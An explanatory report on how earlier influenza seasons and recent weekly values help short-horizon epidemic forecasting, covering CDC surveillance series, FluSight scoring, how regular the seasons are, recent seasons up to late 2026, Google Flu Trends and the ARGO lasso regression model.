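# Seasonality and Long-Run Cycles as Predictors in Short-Horizon Epidemic Forecasting

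## The data, the forecasting task and how forecasts are scored

Short-horizon epidemic forecasting estimates how much of a disease there is now and how much there will be over the next few weeks. Forecasters work from a surveillance series, which is a count or rate of disease that a health agency publishes regularly for one place, usually every week. Many infectious diseases are seasonal, rising and falling at roughly the same time each year, and some also follow cycles of several years. Forecasters may therefore benefit from data on earlier seasons as well as the last few weeks. How much the earlier seasons help depends on how regular the disease is and how many seasons the series covers. The best evidence comes from influenza in the United States, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected forecasts from outside teams since 2013 through its FluSight program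 and scored them against what happened.

### From the hospital to the published figure

Under CDC's *NHSN Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Reporting* (2024), a hospital that admits a patient with influenza on Tuesday, November 24, 2026, counts the admission if the patient has a positive laboratory test on arrival or had one in the previous 14 days. If the result comes back later, the hospital need not correct its count. By the end of Tuesday, December 1, the hospital must send its total new admissions for Sunday to Saturday, November 22 to 28, to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), CDC's reporting system for hospitals. CDC releases a preliminary figure on Wednesday, December 2, and a fuller one on Friday or Saturday. By that Wednesday, the patient's admission is eight days old, and the new week is half over with no published data.

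Forecasters work in that gap. In the 2025–26 season, according to CDC's *FluSight forecast hub*, teams had to submit by 11 p.m. on Wednesday, a few hours after the new data came out. Their first estimate, called a nowcast, was for the week still in progress, which had no data yet. A forecast's horizon is the number of weeks it looks ahead, so the nowcast has horizon 0 and the following three weeks have horizons 1 to 3. The uncertainty is large even at short range. On December 2, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) gave a likely range of 14,200 to 53,300 national admissions for the week ending December 19.

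The outpatient data that FluSight used in its early years were slower still. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* (Lutz, Huynh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of data for week 50, which CDC published in week 51 and teams used for forecasts in week 52. The "one week ahead" target was therefore the previous week and the "two weeks ahead" target was the current week, so only two of the four weekly targets were in the future.

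Published figures can change as more hospitals report. On December 2, 2026, fewer than 80 percent of hospitals had sent complete data for the latest week in 33 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. Late reports mostly raise the numbers. *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the data documentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi forecasting group, reports that 20 percent of values for the preceding two months are revised. The median difference between the lowest and highest figures for the same week is 2 percent, but a few values have changed by as much as from 10 to 100.

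### Three records of influenza

The longest of the three US series measures the share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever of at least 100°F and a cough or sore throat. It begins with the 1997–98 season, but *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* notes that CDC reported nothing for weeks 21 to 39 in the first six seasons. About 4,000 volunteer clinics and practices now report each week, according to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, and CDC weights the results by state population.

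ILI data depend on symptoms and on visits to the doctor, and both can change for reasons other than influenza. CDC's *PERCENTAGE OF VISITS FOR INFLUENZA-LIKE-ILLNESS REPORTED BY ILINet 2025-2026 Season* shows that ILI accounted for 3.1 percent of visits (70,418 of 2,302,654) in week 48 of 2025, which included Thanksgiving, up from 2.5 percent the week before. Most of that increase, which could be mistaken for the start of an epidemic, came from a 14 percent fall in total visits, while ILI visits rose by only 6 percent. Holidays recur every year, so part of the seasonal pattern in ILI reflects when people visit the doctor.

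To track influenza more closely, forecasters often multiply ILI by the share of laboratory specimens that test positive for the virus. The product, ILI+, approximates the share of visits by patients who have influenza. If 3 percent of visits are for ILI and 20 percent of tests are positive, ILI+ is 0.6 percent. Both inputs are subject to revision. CDC revises ILI every week and finalizes it only several weeks after the season ends, as *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (2019) explains. *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013) compared the first and second postings of the positive share for nine parts of the country over six weeks. The share had risen in 46 of 54 cases, apparently because positive results take longer to report. Revisions can also move a peak that seemed to have passed. In *Week 51 Influenza Forecast for the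 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2012), Atlanta's ILI+ was clearly higher for week 49 than for week 50 until one revision reversed the order.

Revisions also affect how methods are judged, because a test on past seasons that uses the final figures gives the model information that nobody had at the time. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), which estimated ILI from internet searches, therefore included a check that used each past week's figure as it stood at the time of the estimate, wherever CDC had kept the old version.

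Hospital data measure severe illness confirmed by a laboratory test. The older hospital series, FluSurv-NET, gives admissions with confirmed influenza per 100,000 people, for children since 2003–04 and for adults since 2005–06. It covers more than 90 counties in 14 states, about a tenth of the population. However, doctors do not test every patient, and testing has changed over the years. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Flusion*, a forecasting model that draws on all three series. They scaled up each FluSurv-NET season, with larger corrections for the early seasons.

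NHSN admissions, the newest series, count patients admitted to hospitals in every state. The series begins in August 2020, but hospitals did not have to report influenza admissions until February 2, 2022. The requirement lapsed at the end of April 2024 and returned on November 1, 2024, and reporting was voluntary in between. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* that the counts were stable, with 94 percent of state-level updates in 2021–22 changing the figure by fewer than 10 admissions. This better measure has a short record, which at the start of the 2023–24 season included only one season of ordinary shape.

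### FluSight

FluSight has run every season since 2013–14 except 2020–21, when there was little influenza. University groups, companies and government laboratories submit forecasts weekly from autumn to spring; 43 groups contributed to the combined forecast of December 2, 2026. Until the pandemic, teams mainly forecast ILI, nationally and by region. They predicted its value one to four weeks ahead, the start of the season, and the week and height of its peak. COVID-19 made ILI a poor target because it changed people's habits of seeing a doctor and has much the same symptoms. From 2021–22, CDC asked instead for forecasts of weekly hospital admissions for the country, each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. The FluSight ensemble takes the median of the teams' forecasts. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten seasons,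 found that the ensemble ranked among the best forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently ahead.

### Recent values, time of year and longer cycles

A forecaster can draw three kinds of information from a weekly series. The latest values show the current level of the epidemic and whether it is rising or falling. The time of year shows what usually happens next. Influenza most often peaks between December and February, so 5,000 weekly admissions in late November suggest a rise, while the same number in March suggests a fall. Finally, the series may contain a multi-year cycle, such as a large epidemic every second winter, which a forecaster can detect only by comparing whole seasons.

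A lag is an earlier value used as an input to a forecast. Lag 1 is last week's value and lag 52 is the value 52 weeks ago. Lag 52 reflects the time of year, but also whatever was peculiar to last season. For example, national admissions peaked in early December in 2022 and in the last week of December in 2023, so a model that relied heavily on lag 52 would have predicted the second peak weeks too early. Averaging over many seasons reduces the effect of such peculiarities, but it also blurs any two-year cycle, which the forecaster would need lag 104 to capture.

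Two simple forecasts serve as baselines. The flat baseline repeats the latest reported value at every horizon. FluSight's version adds a range based on past week-to-week changes in the same place, counting each change as both a rise and a fall, and uses no information about the season. It tends to be too low while an epidemic grows and too high while it shrinks. A seasonal baseline uses only past seasons. Its fullest form is the climatological forecast, which gives the spread of values seen in past seasons at each week of the year. Delphi's *Recent scores* (2026) tracks one baseline of each kind alongside the teams' models. A method that combines recent values with past seasons should beat both, and its margin over a model that uses only recent values measures how much the past seasons add.

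### Scores

Single-number forecasts are usually scored by root-mean-squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Errors of 10, 10 and 40 admissions give an RMSE of 24.5, compared with an average error of 20, because squaring gives large errors more weight. RMSE does not account for how sure the forecaster was.

FluSight teams state their uncertainty as quantiles. The quantile at level 0.9 is the value below which the forecaster expects the outcome to fall nine times in ten, and teams give 23 such values, from level 0.01 to 0.99. If *q* is the quantile at level α and *z* is the outcome, the quantile score is

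QS = α × max(*z* − *q*, 0) + (1 − α) × max(*q* − *z*, 0)

At level 0.9, each admission by which the outcome exceeds the quantile adds 0.9 to the quantile score, and each admission by which it falls below adds 0.1. The weighted interval score (WIS) is twice the average of the quantile scores over all levels, and lower scores are better. If the median were the only quantile, the WIS would equal the absolute error.

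Suppose two forecasters both expect 100 admissions, one with a wide range and one with a narrow range, and the outcome is 150. With three levels in place of 23, the sums are:

| Level | Wide forecast | Quantile score | Narrow forecast | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 9 | 90 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 3 | 110 | 36 |
| WIS | | 24.7 | | 44.7 |

Both medians miss by 50, but the narrow forecast scores far worse because its upper quantile was much too low. If the outcome had been 105, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with a WIS of 3.0 against 9.7.

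Relative WIS compares a model with the flat baseline. Because teams skip some weeks and places, the calculation takes the ratio of WIS for each pair of models on the forecasts both made, averages each model's ratios, and divides by the baseline's average. A value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline. In 2021–22, the best model in Mathis and colleagues' evaluation had an average WIS of 12.54, compared with 16.99 for the flat baseline. Its relative WIS was 0.74, or roughly a quarter less error than the baseline.

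Scoring forecasts on raw counts gives most weight to large states and to the peak, while scoring on logarithms gives equal weight to equal proportional errors. In 2022–23 one Johns Hopkins model had a relative WIS of 1.88 on raw counts, the worst in the table, and 0.82 on logarithms, which is better than the baseline. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* used logarithms. Forecasts in the ILI seasons were scored with a measure based on the probability they gave to values near the outcome, so their scores are not on the same scale as later ones.

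Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. A 95 percent interval should contain 95 percent of outcomes, and lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident. High coverage alone doesn't make a forecast good, since a range from zero to a million would always contain the outcome, so evaluators consider coverage together with the WIS. In 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95 percent intervals contained 86 percent of outcomes one week ahead and 78 percent four weeks ahead. In its worst week, in late November 2022, when admissions were climbing steeply, one-week coverage was 29 percent.

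## How regular influenza seasons are

Past seasons help forecast the next one only to the extent that it resembles them. Influenza in the United States returns almost every winter, and its peak nearly always falls between December and March. Peak height varies much more than timing, and in one set of hospital records it rose almost twentyfold from one winter to the next. The season's start, length and number of waves also differ from year to year, though less than peak height does.

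### Start and peak

CDC dates the peak of a flu season by the share of respiratory specimens that test positive for influenza. According to CDC's *The Flu Season*, February was the most common peak month from 1982–83 to 2017–18, but it accounted for fewer than half of the peaks. Of the 36 seasons, 15 peaked in February, 7 in December, and 6 each in January and March. Fortune (2025) reported a newer count from CDC's records, through 2023–24, with 17 peaks in February and 9 in December.

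December peaks seem to have become more common. An earlier edition of CDC's *The Flu Season* counted 14 February peaks and 4 December peaks in the 30 seasons to 2011–12. Subtracting those from the newest edition's counts leaves 3 February peaks and 5 December peaks in the 12 seasons since. At least three of those five December peaks came before COVID-19, so the pandemic cannot explain the whole shift. The shift could be due to chance, because 12 seasons is a small sample.

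Monthly counts hide differences of several weeks in when seasons peak. In *Seasonal Synchronization of Influenza in the United States Older Adult Population*, Wenger and Naumova (2010) examined 248,889 hospital stays with a diagnosis of influenza among Americans aged 65 and over. They fitted a smooth wave to each of the 13 seasons from 1991 to 2004. The fitted peaks ranged from early December in 2003–04 to mid-February in 1992–93, with an average in the third week of January. A forecaster who predicted the average week every year would have missed the peak by 2.6 weeks on average, and by about five weeks in 2003–04.

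Averaged over the 13 seasons, influenza peaked first in Nevada, Utah and California and last in Maine, 3.7 weeks after Nevada. Wenger and Naumova concluded that states usually peak within four weeks of one another. That figure compares long-run averages, so the gap in a single season can be wider. But most states were early or late when the national season was, so a forecaster for Maine can learn a good deal from what has already happened in Nevada.

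The start of the season also varies. According to the CDC, influenza activity often begins to increase in October. *Influenza Season Is Here Early This Year* (Epic Research, 2026), an analysis of electronic health records, reports that influenza visits reached 140.6 per 100,000 patients in the week of September 13, 2026. In 2024 and 2025, they did not reach that rate until early November, about seven weeks later.

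The peak date also depends on what one measures. The table below draws mainly on CDC's *Influenza Activity in the United States during the 2024–25 Season*.

| Season | ILI | Influenza's share of emergency visits | Hospital admissions | Influenza's share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | mid-November | 6.7%, week ending November 26 | early December | 1.6%, mid-December |
| 2023–24 | late December | 5.8%, week ending December 30 | last week of December | 1.4%, early January |
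| 2024–25 | 7.9%, week ending February 8 | 8.4%, week ending February 1 | 54,272, week ending February 8 | 2.8%, week ending February 15 |

The 2022–23 season peaked between mid-November and mid-December, depending on the measure. Deaths peak later than emergency visits, and ILI can peak at a different time from influenza because other viruses also cause it. In 2024–25, for example, ILI in the Mountain region and the Pacific Northwest peaked in the last week of December, while influenza admissions in both regions peaked in the second week of February. Admissions in all ten federal regions peaked within three weeks of one another.

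### Height, length and number of waves

In Wenger and Naumova's data, the size of the fitted seasonal wave rose from 6.3 hospital stays per million older adults in 2002–03, the smallest of the 13 seasons, to 116.1 in 2003–04, the largest. A forecaster who used lag 52 in the second winter would have expected almost no wave. Unsmoothed weekly counts show a similar range, with peak weeks of 358 stays in the mildest season and 7,148 in 1999–2000. Some of this variation may reflect doctors recording influenza more readily when they know it is circulating, because the data are based on diagnosis codes, not laboratory tests.

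Seasons with confirmed cases differ less, but still considerably. Hospitalization rates in 2024–25 were 1.8 to 2.8 times the median for seasons since 2010–11, depending on the age group, according to the 2025 CDC study *Influenza-Associated Hospitalizations During a High Severity Season*.

Wenger and Naumova also found that earlier seasons tended to be larger, with a rank correlation of −0.5 between peak week and peak height. That leaves about three-quarters of the variation in rank unexplained, so a late season can still be large, as 2024–25 was.

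Season length is steadier. It is often measured as the number of weeks ILI is at or above CDC's national baseline, which separates the season from the rest of the year. The 2024–25 season lasted 17 weeks by this measure, which CDC considers similar to seasons before the pandemic, and the 2025–26 season lasted 15. Length varies more among regions than it does nationally. In 2024–25, ILI was elevated for 12 weeks in the Mountain region and 22 in New England and the Mid-Atlantic.

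Many seasons have a second, smaller wave, usually of influenza type B after type A has passed. Budd (2026), in *Influenza Activity in the United States*, found type B more frequent late in the season in six of the ten seasons before COVID-19 and two of the five since. Activity can also pause before the peak. In late December 2024 and early January 2025, influenza's share of emergency visits leveled off or fell for two weeks before climbing to its peak in February, so a forecaster who took the pause for the peak would have been five weeks early. CDC often sees such a pause, partly because people seek care differently around the holidays.

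### Influenza outside the United States

Influenza peaks in winter in most places with a temperate climate. *Latitudinal Variations in Seasonal Activity of Influenza and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* (Bloom-Feshbach, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) compiled laboratory data on influenza from 77 locations, excluding the 2009 pandemic. February was the most common peak month among the 46 locations in the temperate north. Seven locations did not fit the winter pattern. Influenza peaked in October or November in Edmonton, New Delhi and Riyadh, and in April in some years in Seoul. Bhaktapur in Nepal, Okinawa and Taipei had peaks in both winter and summer. The review included studies as short as one year, so a single unusual season may explain some of these exceptions.

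In the temperate south, influenza peaked between June and September in all 20 locations, most often in July. The tropics had no common peak month, and epidemics there typically lasted five or six months, compared with three in the temperate north. Peaks tended to come later in the season farther from the equator, but in the Northern Hemisphere, latitude accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in timing.

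In the subtropics, even the number of influenza epidemics per year is uncertain. *Seasonal pattern of influenza activity in a subtropical city, China, 2010–2015* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) found peaks in Hefei, in eastern China, from December to February and again in June and July. The half-yearly wave made up about 40 percent of the combined size of the yearly and half-yearly waves, but it was statistically clear only from 2013 to 2015. The researchers could not identify why some years had one peak and others had two. The share of visits for ILI showed no distinct cycle until they multiplied it by the share of positive tests, which is how ILI+ is calculated.

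### Why winter, and why the height varies

Researchers have proposed several causes for the winter peak. Experiments and US epidemic records suggest that the virus survives longer and spreads more easily when the air holds little water vapor. People spend more time indoors in cold weather and gather for the holidays, and school terms bring children together from autumn to spring. Resistance to infection may also fall in winter because of low vitamin D, dry airways or changes in the hormone melatonin. Bloom-Feshbach and colleagues concluded that no single factor explains the patterns around the world. The summer peaks in Hefei, for instance, are hard to attribute to dry air.

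All of these causes recur at about the same time each year, which keeps epidemics in winter. Immunity does not change on a fixed yearly schedule, because the share of people who are susceptible depends on how many caught influenza in recent years, how many were vaccinated, and how much the virus has changed since.

The share of people who are susceptible affects an epidemic's height more than its time of year, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that each infected person would infect 1.6 others in winter and 1.2 in summer if everyone were susceptible. If only 70 percent of people are susceptible, those numbers drop to 1.12 and 0.84. An epidemic grows when the number is above 1, so this one can grow in winter but not in summer. If 80 percent are susceptible, the numbers are 1.28 and 0.96, and the epidemic is still confined to the colder months, but its peak is about five times as high.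 In the standard epidemic model, in which people pass from susceptible to infected to immune, the share of the population infected at the peak rises from 0.4 percent to 2.1 percent, with transmission held at its winter level.

The larger epidemic also grows faster and peaks sooner, which may be why Wenger and Naumova found that early seasons tended to be large. If 90 percent of people were susceptible, as roughly happens when a new strain appears, the effective reproduction number in summer would be 1.08 and the virus could spread at any time of year.

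### From the 2009 pandemic to autumn 2026

In 2009 a new H1N1 virus caused one wave in the spring, after the ordinary season had ended, and a second that peaked in October, which CDC counts as the peak of the 2009–10 season. ILI reached 7.7 percent of visits, 5.4 percentage points above the baseline, the largest excess CDC has recorded. The disruption could last beyond the pandemic year. *Using an Adjusted Serfling Regression Model to Improve the Early Warning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2015) reports that in Beijing 72.8 percent of specimens were positive at the peak in November 2009, compared with 23.1 to 43.6 percent in the six other seasons studied. The next season there peaked in early October 2010, and later peaks again fell between late January and early March.

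The measures people took against COVID-19 also suppressed influenza, and in 2020–21 there was so little that CDC could not identify a peak. Influenza came back weakly in 2021–22 in two waves, and the second lasted from spring into June. Influenza's share of all deaths that season never exceeded 0.2 percent.

The 2022–23 season was early, plausibly because fewer people than usual had recent immunity. Emergency visits for influenza peaked five weeks later in the 2023–24 season, at a somewhat lower level.

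In 2024–25 the peak moved back to February, and the season was the most severe since 2017–18. The cumulative hospitalization rate in FluSurv-NET, the older hospital series, reached 128.3 per 100,000 people, the highest since at least 2010–11. The peak weekly rate of 13.7 tied the record. Relative to each season's baseline, the ILI peak ranked third, after 2009–10 and 2017–18, although its raw level was higher than in the 2009 pandemic. CDC advises comparing peaks with baselines because the clinics that report change from year to year.

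The 2025–26 season came in two waves. The first was mostly A(H3N2), a subtype of influenza A, and peaked in late December. In the week ending December 27, 2025, 32.9 percent of specimens tested positive, 30.5 percent for type A and 2.4 percent for type B, according to CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report*. In the week ending February 21, 2026, 17.9 percent tested positive, 8.0 percent for type A and 9.9 percent for type B, according to that week's report. The second wave peaked in March, according to a CDC epidemiologist's briefing summarized in the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit's *Immunize Weekly Summary* (2026). The season's cumulative hospitalization rate was the third highest since 2010–11, behind 2024–25 and 2017–18, and the rate among children aged 5 to 17 was the highest in that period.

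The current season began unusually early. *Did flu season start early in America?* (Mackay, 2026) dates the rise in cases to August. Epic Research found that the visit rate in mid-September was about double that of the previous two years, although CDC's report for the week ending September 26 still described influenza activity as low. By October 23, the hospitalization rate was the highest for that point in the season since 2010, according to ABC News' *Flu hospitalization rate at highest level for this time of year* (2026). In mid-November, 11.8 percent of specimens were positive, compared with 2 percent a year earlier. The share was higher around Thanksgiving in 2022, when it reached 14.7 percent, according to *Map shows where flu cases are surging ahead of Thanksgiving* (Gibbs, 2026).

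CDC's latest update, published December 4, covers the week ending November 28. According to ABC News' *Flu is surging across the US, fueled by shopping and holiday gatherings* (2026), 30 states had high or very high levels of influenza-like illness (ILI), nearly twice as many as the week before, and about 5 percent of visits were for ILI. Thanksgiving inflates that percentage, but it also inflated the 3.1 percent recorded in Thanksgiving week of 2025, so the two years can be fairly compared. CDC estimates at least 85,000 hospitalizations so far and currently classifies the season as low in severity.

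Almost all of this season's influenza is A(H1N1), which last dominated a US season in 2018–19, according to Mackay. The new variants carry mutations that may help them escape existing immunity, which could explain the season's early start. But CDC's laboratory tests show that most recent A(H1N1) viruses still resemble the one in the vaccine. In its report for the week ending November 21, CDC cautioned that an early start does not necessarily lead to a higher peak or a more severe season.

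### CDC's season outlooks

Each August, CDC publishes an outlook for the coming respiratory season, which is a useful test of how much anyone can predict about a season's size before it starts. CDC bases the outlooks on expert judgment and past seasons, and describes them as planning scenarios rather than forecasts.

For 2024–25, CDC and outside experts gave a nearly 80 percent chance that the combined peak of hospitalizations for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) would be similar to or lower than the year before, according to the American Hospital Association's *CDC expects similar or lower number of hospitalizations in respiratory disease season* (2024). The combined peak was 19.3 per 100,000, compared with 21 the year before, so the outlook was right overall, but it was wrong for influenza. According to CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*,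 the experts had expected an influenza peak similar to or lower than the last one, but the season was the first of high severity in seven years. Smaller waves of COVID-19 and RSV offset the error in the combined outlook.

CDC expected a moderate influenza season in 2025–26 because it had never seen two high-severity seasons in a row in more than 20 years of records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC projects moderate flu season*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one season in six were highly severe, independently of the season before, 20 seasons would contain about 0.5 back-to-back pairs on average, so finding none would be unsurprising.

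The prediction nevertheless held. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* rates the season as moderate across all ages and puts the combined peak at 16.6 per 100,000, within the expected 20 percent of the previous season's 19.5. But "moderate" covers a wide range. Influenza hospitalizations peaked at 13.3 per 100,000, just below the previous winter's 13.7, which had tied the record. The label would have been of little use for forecasting weekly admissions. Two outlooks are also too few to show whether the method has any skill.

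### What a forecaster can rely on

Influenza seasons have in some respects returned to their pattern before COVID-19. The 2024–25 season peaked in February and lasted about as long as earlier seasons. In 2025–26, a type B wave followed the type A wave, as it often did before the pandemic. The Vermont Department of Health's *2025-26 Weekly Flu Activity Report* also describes that season as closer to the pre-pandemic pattern.

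It is less clear whether the peak now tends to come earlier. By Budd's count, 5 of 22 seasons before the pandemic peaked in November or December, compared with 3 of 5 since. If the pre-pandemic rate still applied, three or more such peaks in five seasons would happen by chance about one time in twelve. This and the earlier rise in December peaks suggest a shift, but the evidence is not yet strong enough for a forecaster to discard the older seasons. It is also unclear whether seasons are becoming more severe. Two of the three highest hospitalization rates since 2010–11 came in the last two seasons, though changes in how often hospitals test could account for part of this.

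The safest assumption, outside a pandemic or its aftermath, is that influenza activity will be low in summer, rise in autumn and peak between late November and March. Within that window, past seasons are better for estimating the chance that the peak has passed than for predicting its date. On December 31, that chance is 23 percent based on the pre-pandemic seasons, 60 percent based on the seasons since, and 30 percent based on all 27 together. A forecast that picks one peak week from the calendar alone will often be wrong by two or three weeks, which is most of FluSight's forecasting range.

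Last season's peak height is a poor guide to this season's, and an early start is only a weak one. Most of the information about height has to come from the current season's data, including data from states where the epidemic is further along. Past seasons are still useful for setting the range of the forecast. At the end of November 2026, they support a forecast that admissions will probably keep rising for some weeks, with an interval wide enough to include both an early peak in December and a February peak as high as the one in 2025.

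## Past weekly values as regression inputs

A forecaster with several years of weekly data can use past values as inputs to a regression, which estimates this week's figure as a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights fitted to the data. The weight on lag 1, the value one week earlier, shows how closely one week follows another. The weight on lag 52, the value 52 weeks earlier, shows how closely one season follows the last. Because successive influenza seasons differ so much in height and timing, the weight on lag 52 should usually be small. The best-known models of this kind combine all 52 lags with internet search data. Their developers wanted to fix Google Flu Trends, which used no past values.

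### What Google Flu Trends left out

Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate the current level of ILI one or two weeks before CDC published its own figure. Its engineers screened 50 million search terms for those whose volume had moved with ILI in the past, chose 45, and combined them into a single variable. The model estimated each week's ILI from that variable alone, without using CDC's figures for earlier weeks or the time of year.

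The first version of Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 pandemic. Google revised it that year, but from August 2011 to September 2013 the new version's estimate exceeded CDC's figure in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in the 2012–13 season it was more than double. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) attributes the errors partly to changes in Google's search engine and partly to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports or any estimate of seasonality.

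In an earlier analysis, the same researchers found that one week's error predicted the next, and that the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year. A forecaster can correct such errors. If last week's estimate was 1.5 points above CDC's figure, this week's is probably too high by a similar amount.

They also built a model from CDC data alone, using past ILI values and terms for the 52-week season, and compared it with Google Flu Trends on weeks they had not used for fitting. Google Flu Trends differed from CDC's figure by an average of 0.486 percentage points, and the CDC-only model differed by 0.311, or 36 percent less. A model that combined the two differed by 0.232, so the search data still improved the estimates. The comparison does not show how much recent weeks and seasonal terms each contributed to the CDC-only model. Recent weeks may have been enough, because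 even CDC data three weeks old gave a better estimate of the current week than Google Flu Trends did.

Google closed the service in August 2015. By then its team had proposed, in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015), a new method that added past ILI values to the search data.

### The ARGO model

*Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, by Yang, Santillana and Kou, introduced the correction to Google Flu Trends that later researchers built on. ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data) includes the latest 52 weekly ILI values among its inputs. An autoregression is a regression of a series on its own past values. Unlike Google Flu Trends, ARGO gives each search term its own weight and recalculates all the weights every week as new CDC data arrive.

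The calculation starts by converting ILI, a share *p* between 0 and 1, to its logit:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When ILI is low, equal proportional changes are about equally large on the logit scale. A rise from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.70, and a rise from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.71. The logit also keeps the final estimate between 0 and 100 percent, whatever the weights. Search volumes, which Google publishes on a scale from 0 to 100, are log-transformed after adding 0.5, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

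If *y*(*t*) is the logit of ILI in week *t*, and *X*₁(*t*) to *X*₁₀₀(*t*) are the logarithms of the volumes of 100 search terms, the equation is

*y*(*t*) = μ + α₁*y*(*t*−1) + … + α₅₂*y*(*t*−52) + β₁*X*₁(*t*) + … + β₁₀₀*X*₁₀₀(*t*) + error

The constant μ, the 52 weights α and the 100 weights β are estimated from the data. Because CDC reports with a delay, the newest ILI value available is *y*(*t*−1), while Google's search volumes cover week *t*. The model uses 52 lags to capture seasonality.

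Suppose, as an invented example, that a regression on the logit of ILI has weights of 0.8 on lag 1, 0.2 on lag 52 and zero on everything else, with no constant. ILI was 2 percent last week, which is −3.89 as a logit. If it was 4 percent in this week last year (−3.18), the weighted sum is 0.8 × (−3.89) + 0.2 × (−3.18) = −3.75, which converts back to 2.3 percent. If it was only 1 percent (−4.60), the sum is −4.03 and the estimate is 1.7 percent. Changing only last year's value moves the estimate by 0.6 percentage points. The lag-52 term always pulls the estimate toward last year's level, which helps only when the two seasons follow a similar course.

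Last year's rate of change may be a better guide than last year's level. If ILI rose from 3.0 to 3.6 percent going into the same week last year, a forecaster who expects the same proportional rise this year would predict an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 percent. A regression on log ILI can do this with weights of 1 on lag 1, 1 on lag 52 and −1 on lag 53. ARGO's estimate for the current week uses lags only up to 52, so the closest it can come is last year's change into the following week, from lag 52 to lag 51.

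### Fitting 152 weights to 104 weeks

Each week, ARGO recalculates its weights from the latest 104 weeks. Yang, Santillana and Kou kept this window short to capture recent changes in how people search. But the model has 153 unknowns (152 weights and a constant), and 104 weeks supply only 104 equations. Ordinary regression fails here because infinitely many sets of weights fit all 104 weeks exactly, noise included, and give different estimates for week 105.

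When a model has more weights than observations, different weights can fit the data equally well but give different forecasts. Suppose a model has two weights, *a* on last week's value and *b* on last year's, and is fitted to a single week in which these values were 2 and 4 and the outcome was 3. Any pair with 2*a* + 4*b* = 3 fits perfectly, such as *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, or *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5. If the next week's inputs are 3 and 2, the first pair forecasts 4.5 and the second forecasts 2.5.

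ARGO avoids this by penalizing large weights. It looks for the weights that minimize

(sum of squared errors over the 104 weeks) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of all α and β)

The second part is an L1 penalty, and a regression that uses one is called a lasso. In the small example, the pair with the smallest sum of absolute values is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.75, so the penalty sets one weight to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, is smallest at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, so it would leave both inputs in the model.

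In the example, the penalty kept last year's value and dropped last week's only because 4 is larger than 2. When data are scarce and the inputs are closely related, as values from neighboring weeks are, a lasso can keep one lag and drop another for reasons that have little to do with influenza.

The size of λ determines how many weights stay nonzero. ARGO chooses it by cross-validation, fitting the model with several values of λ on part of the window and checking each on the rest. In their supplement, Yang, Santillana and Kou compared five forms of penalty on data from January 2007 to March 2009. RMSE relative to the flat baseline, which repeats last week's number, was 0.644 for the L1 version and 1.165 for the L2 version. Giving the lags and the search terms separate penalties did not help, so ARGO uses one λ for both. It kept an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week, and it often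 dropped terms such as "march vacation" that had matched the influenza season by chance.

The penalty makes the calculation possible but adds no information about seasons outside the window. A 104-week window contains each calendar week only twice. Weeks within a season also rise and fall together, so the evidence for the weight on lag 52 amounts to two comparisons, each between one season and the season before it. If the seasons in both pairs happened to be similar, the regression gives last year's value a large weight, which may be wrong for the coming winter.

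ARGO fits both seasonality and search effects on the same two years of data. A longer window would help estimate seasonality because it would contain more pairs of seasons, but it would also include search habits that people have since abandoned.

### Results from 2009 to 2015

Yang, Santillana and Kou tested ARGO from March 29, 2009, to July 11, 2015, giving it ILI reports only for earlier weeks at each step. The table shows each model's RMSE divided by the flat baseline's RMSE, which was 0.348 percentage points over the whole period.

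| Period | Three lags | Three lags and Google Flu Trends | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 pandemic (March 29–December 27) | 0.813 | 0.580 | 0.640 |
| 2010–11 season | 0.794 | 0.602 | 0.596 |
| 2011–12 season | 1.051 | 1.382 | 0.807 |
| 2012–13 season | 1.191 | 1.279 | 0.687 |
| 2013–14 season | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.306 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.928 | 0.906 | 0.438 |
| Whole period | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.608 |

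Over the whole period, ARGO's typical error was about 0.21 points of ILI. A model using only three lags had 0.957 times the error of the flat baseline, and adding Google Flu Trends lowered this ratio to 0.912. Google Flu Trends alone had a ratio of 2.216. ARGO kept its lead on the ILI figures as CDC first published them, with a ratio of 0.565 compared with 0.963 for the three lags. The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, because the mean squared error of the three-lag model was 2.4 times ARGO's, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 3.7.

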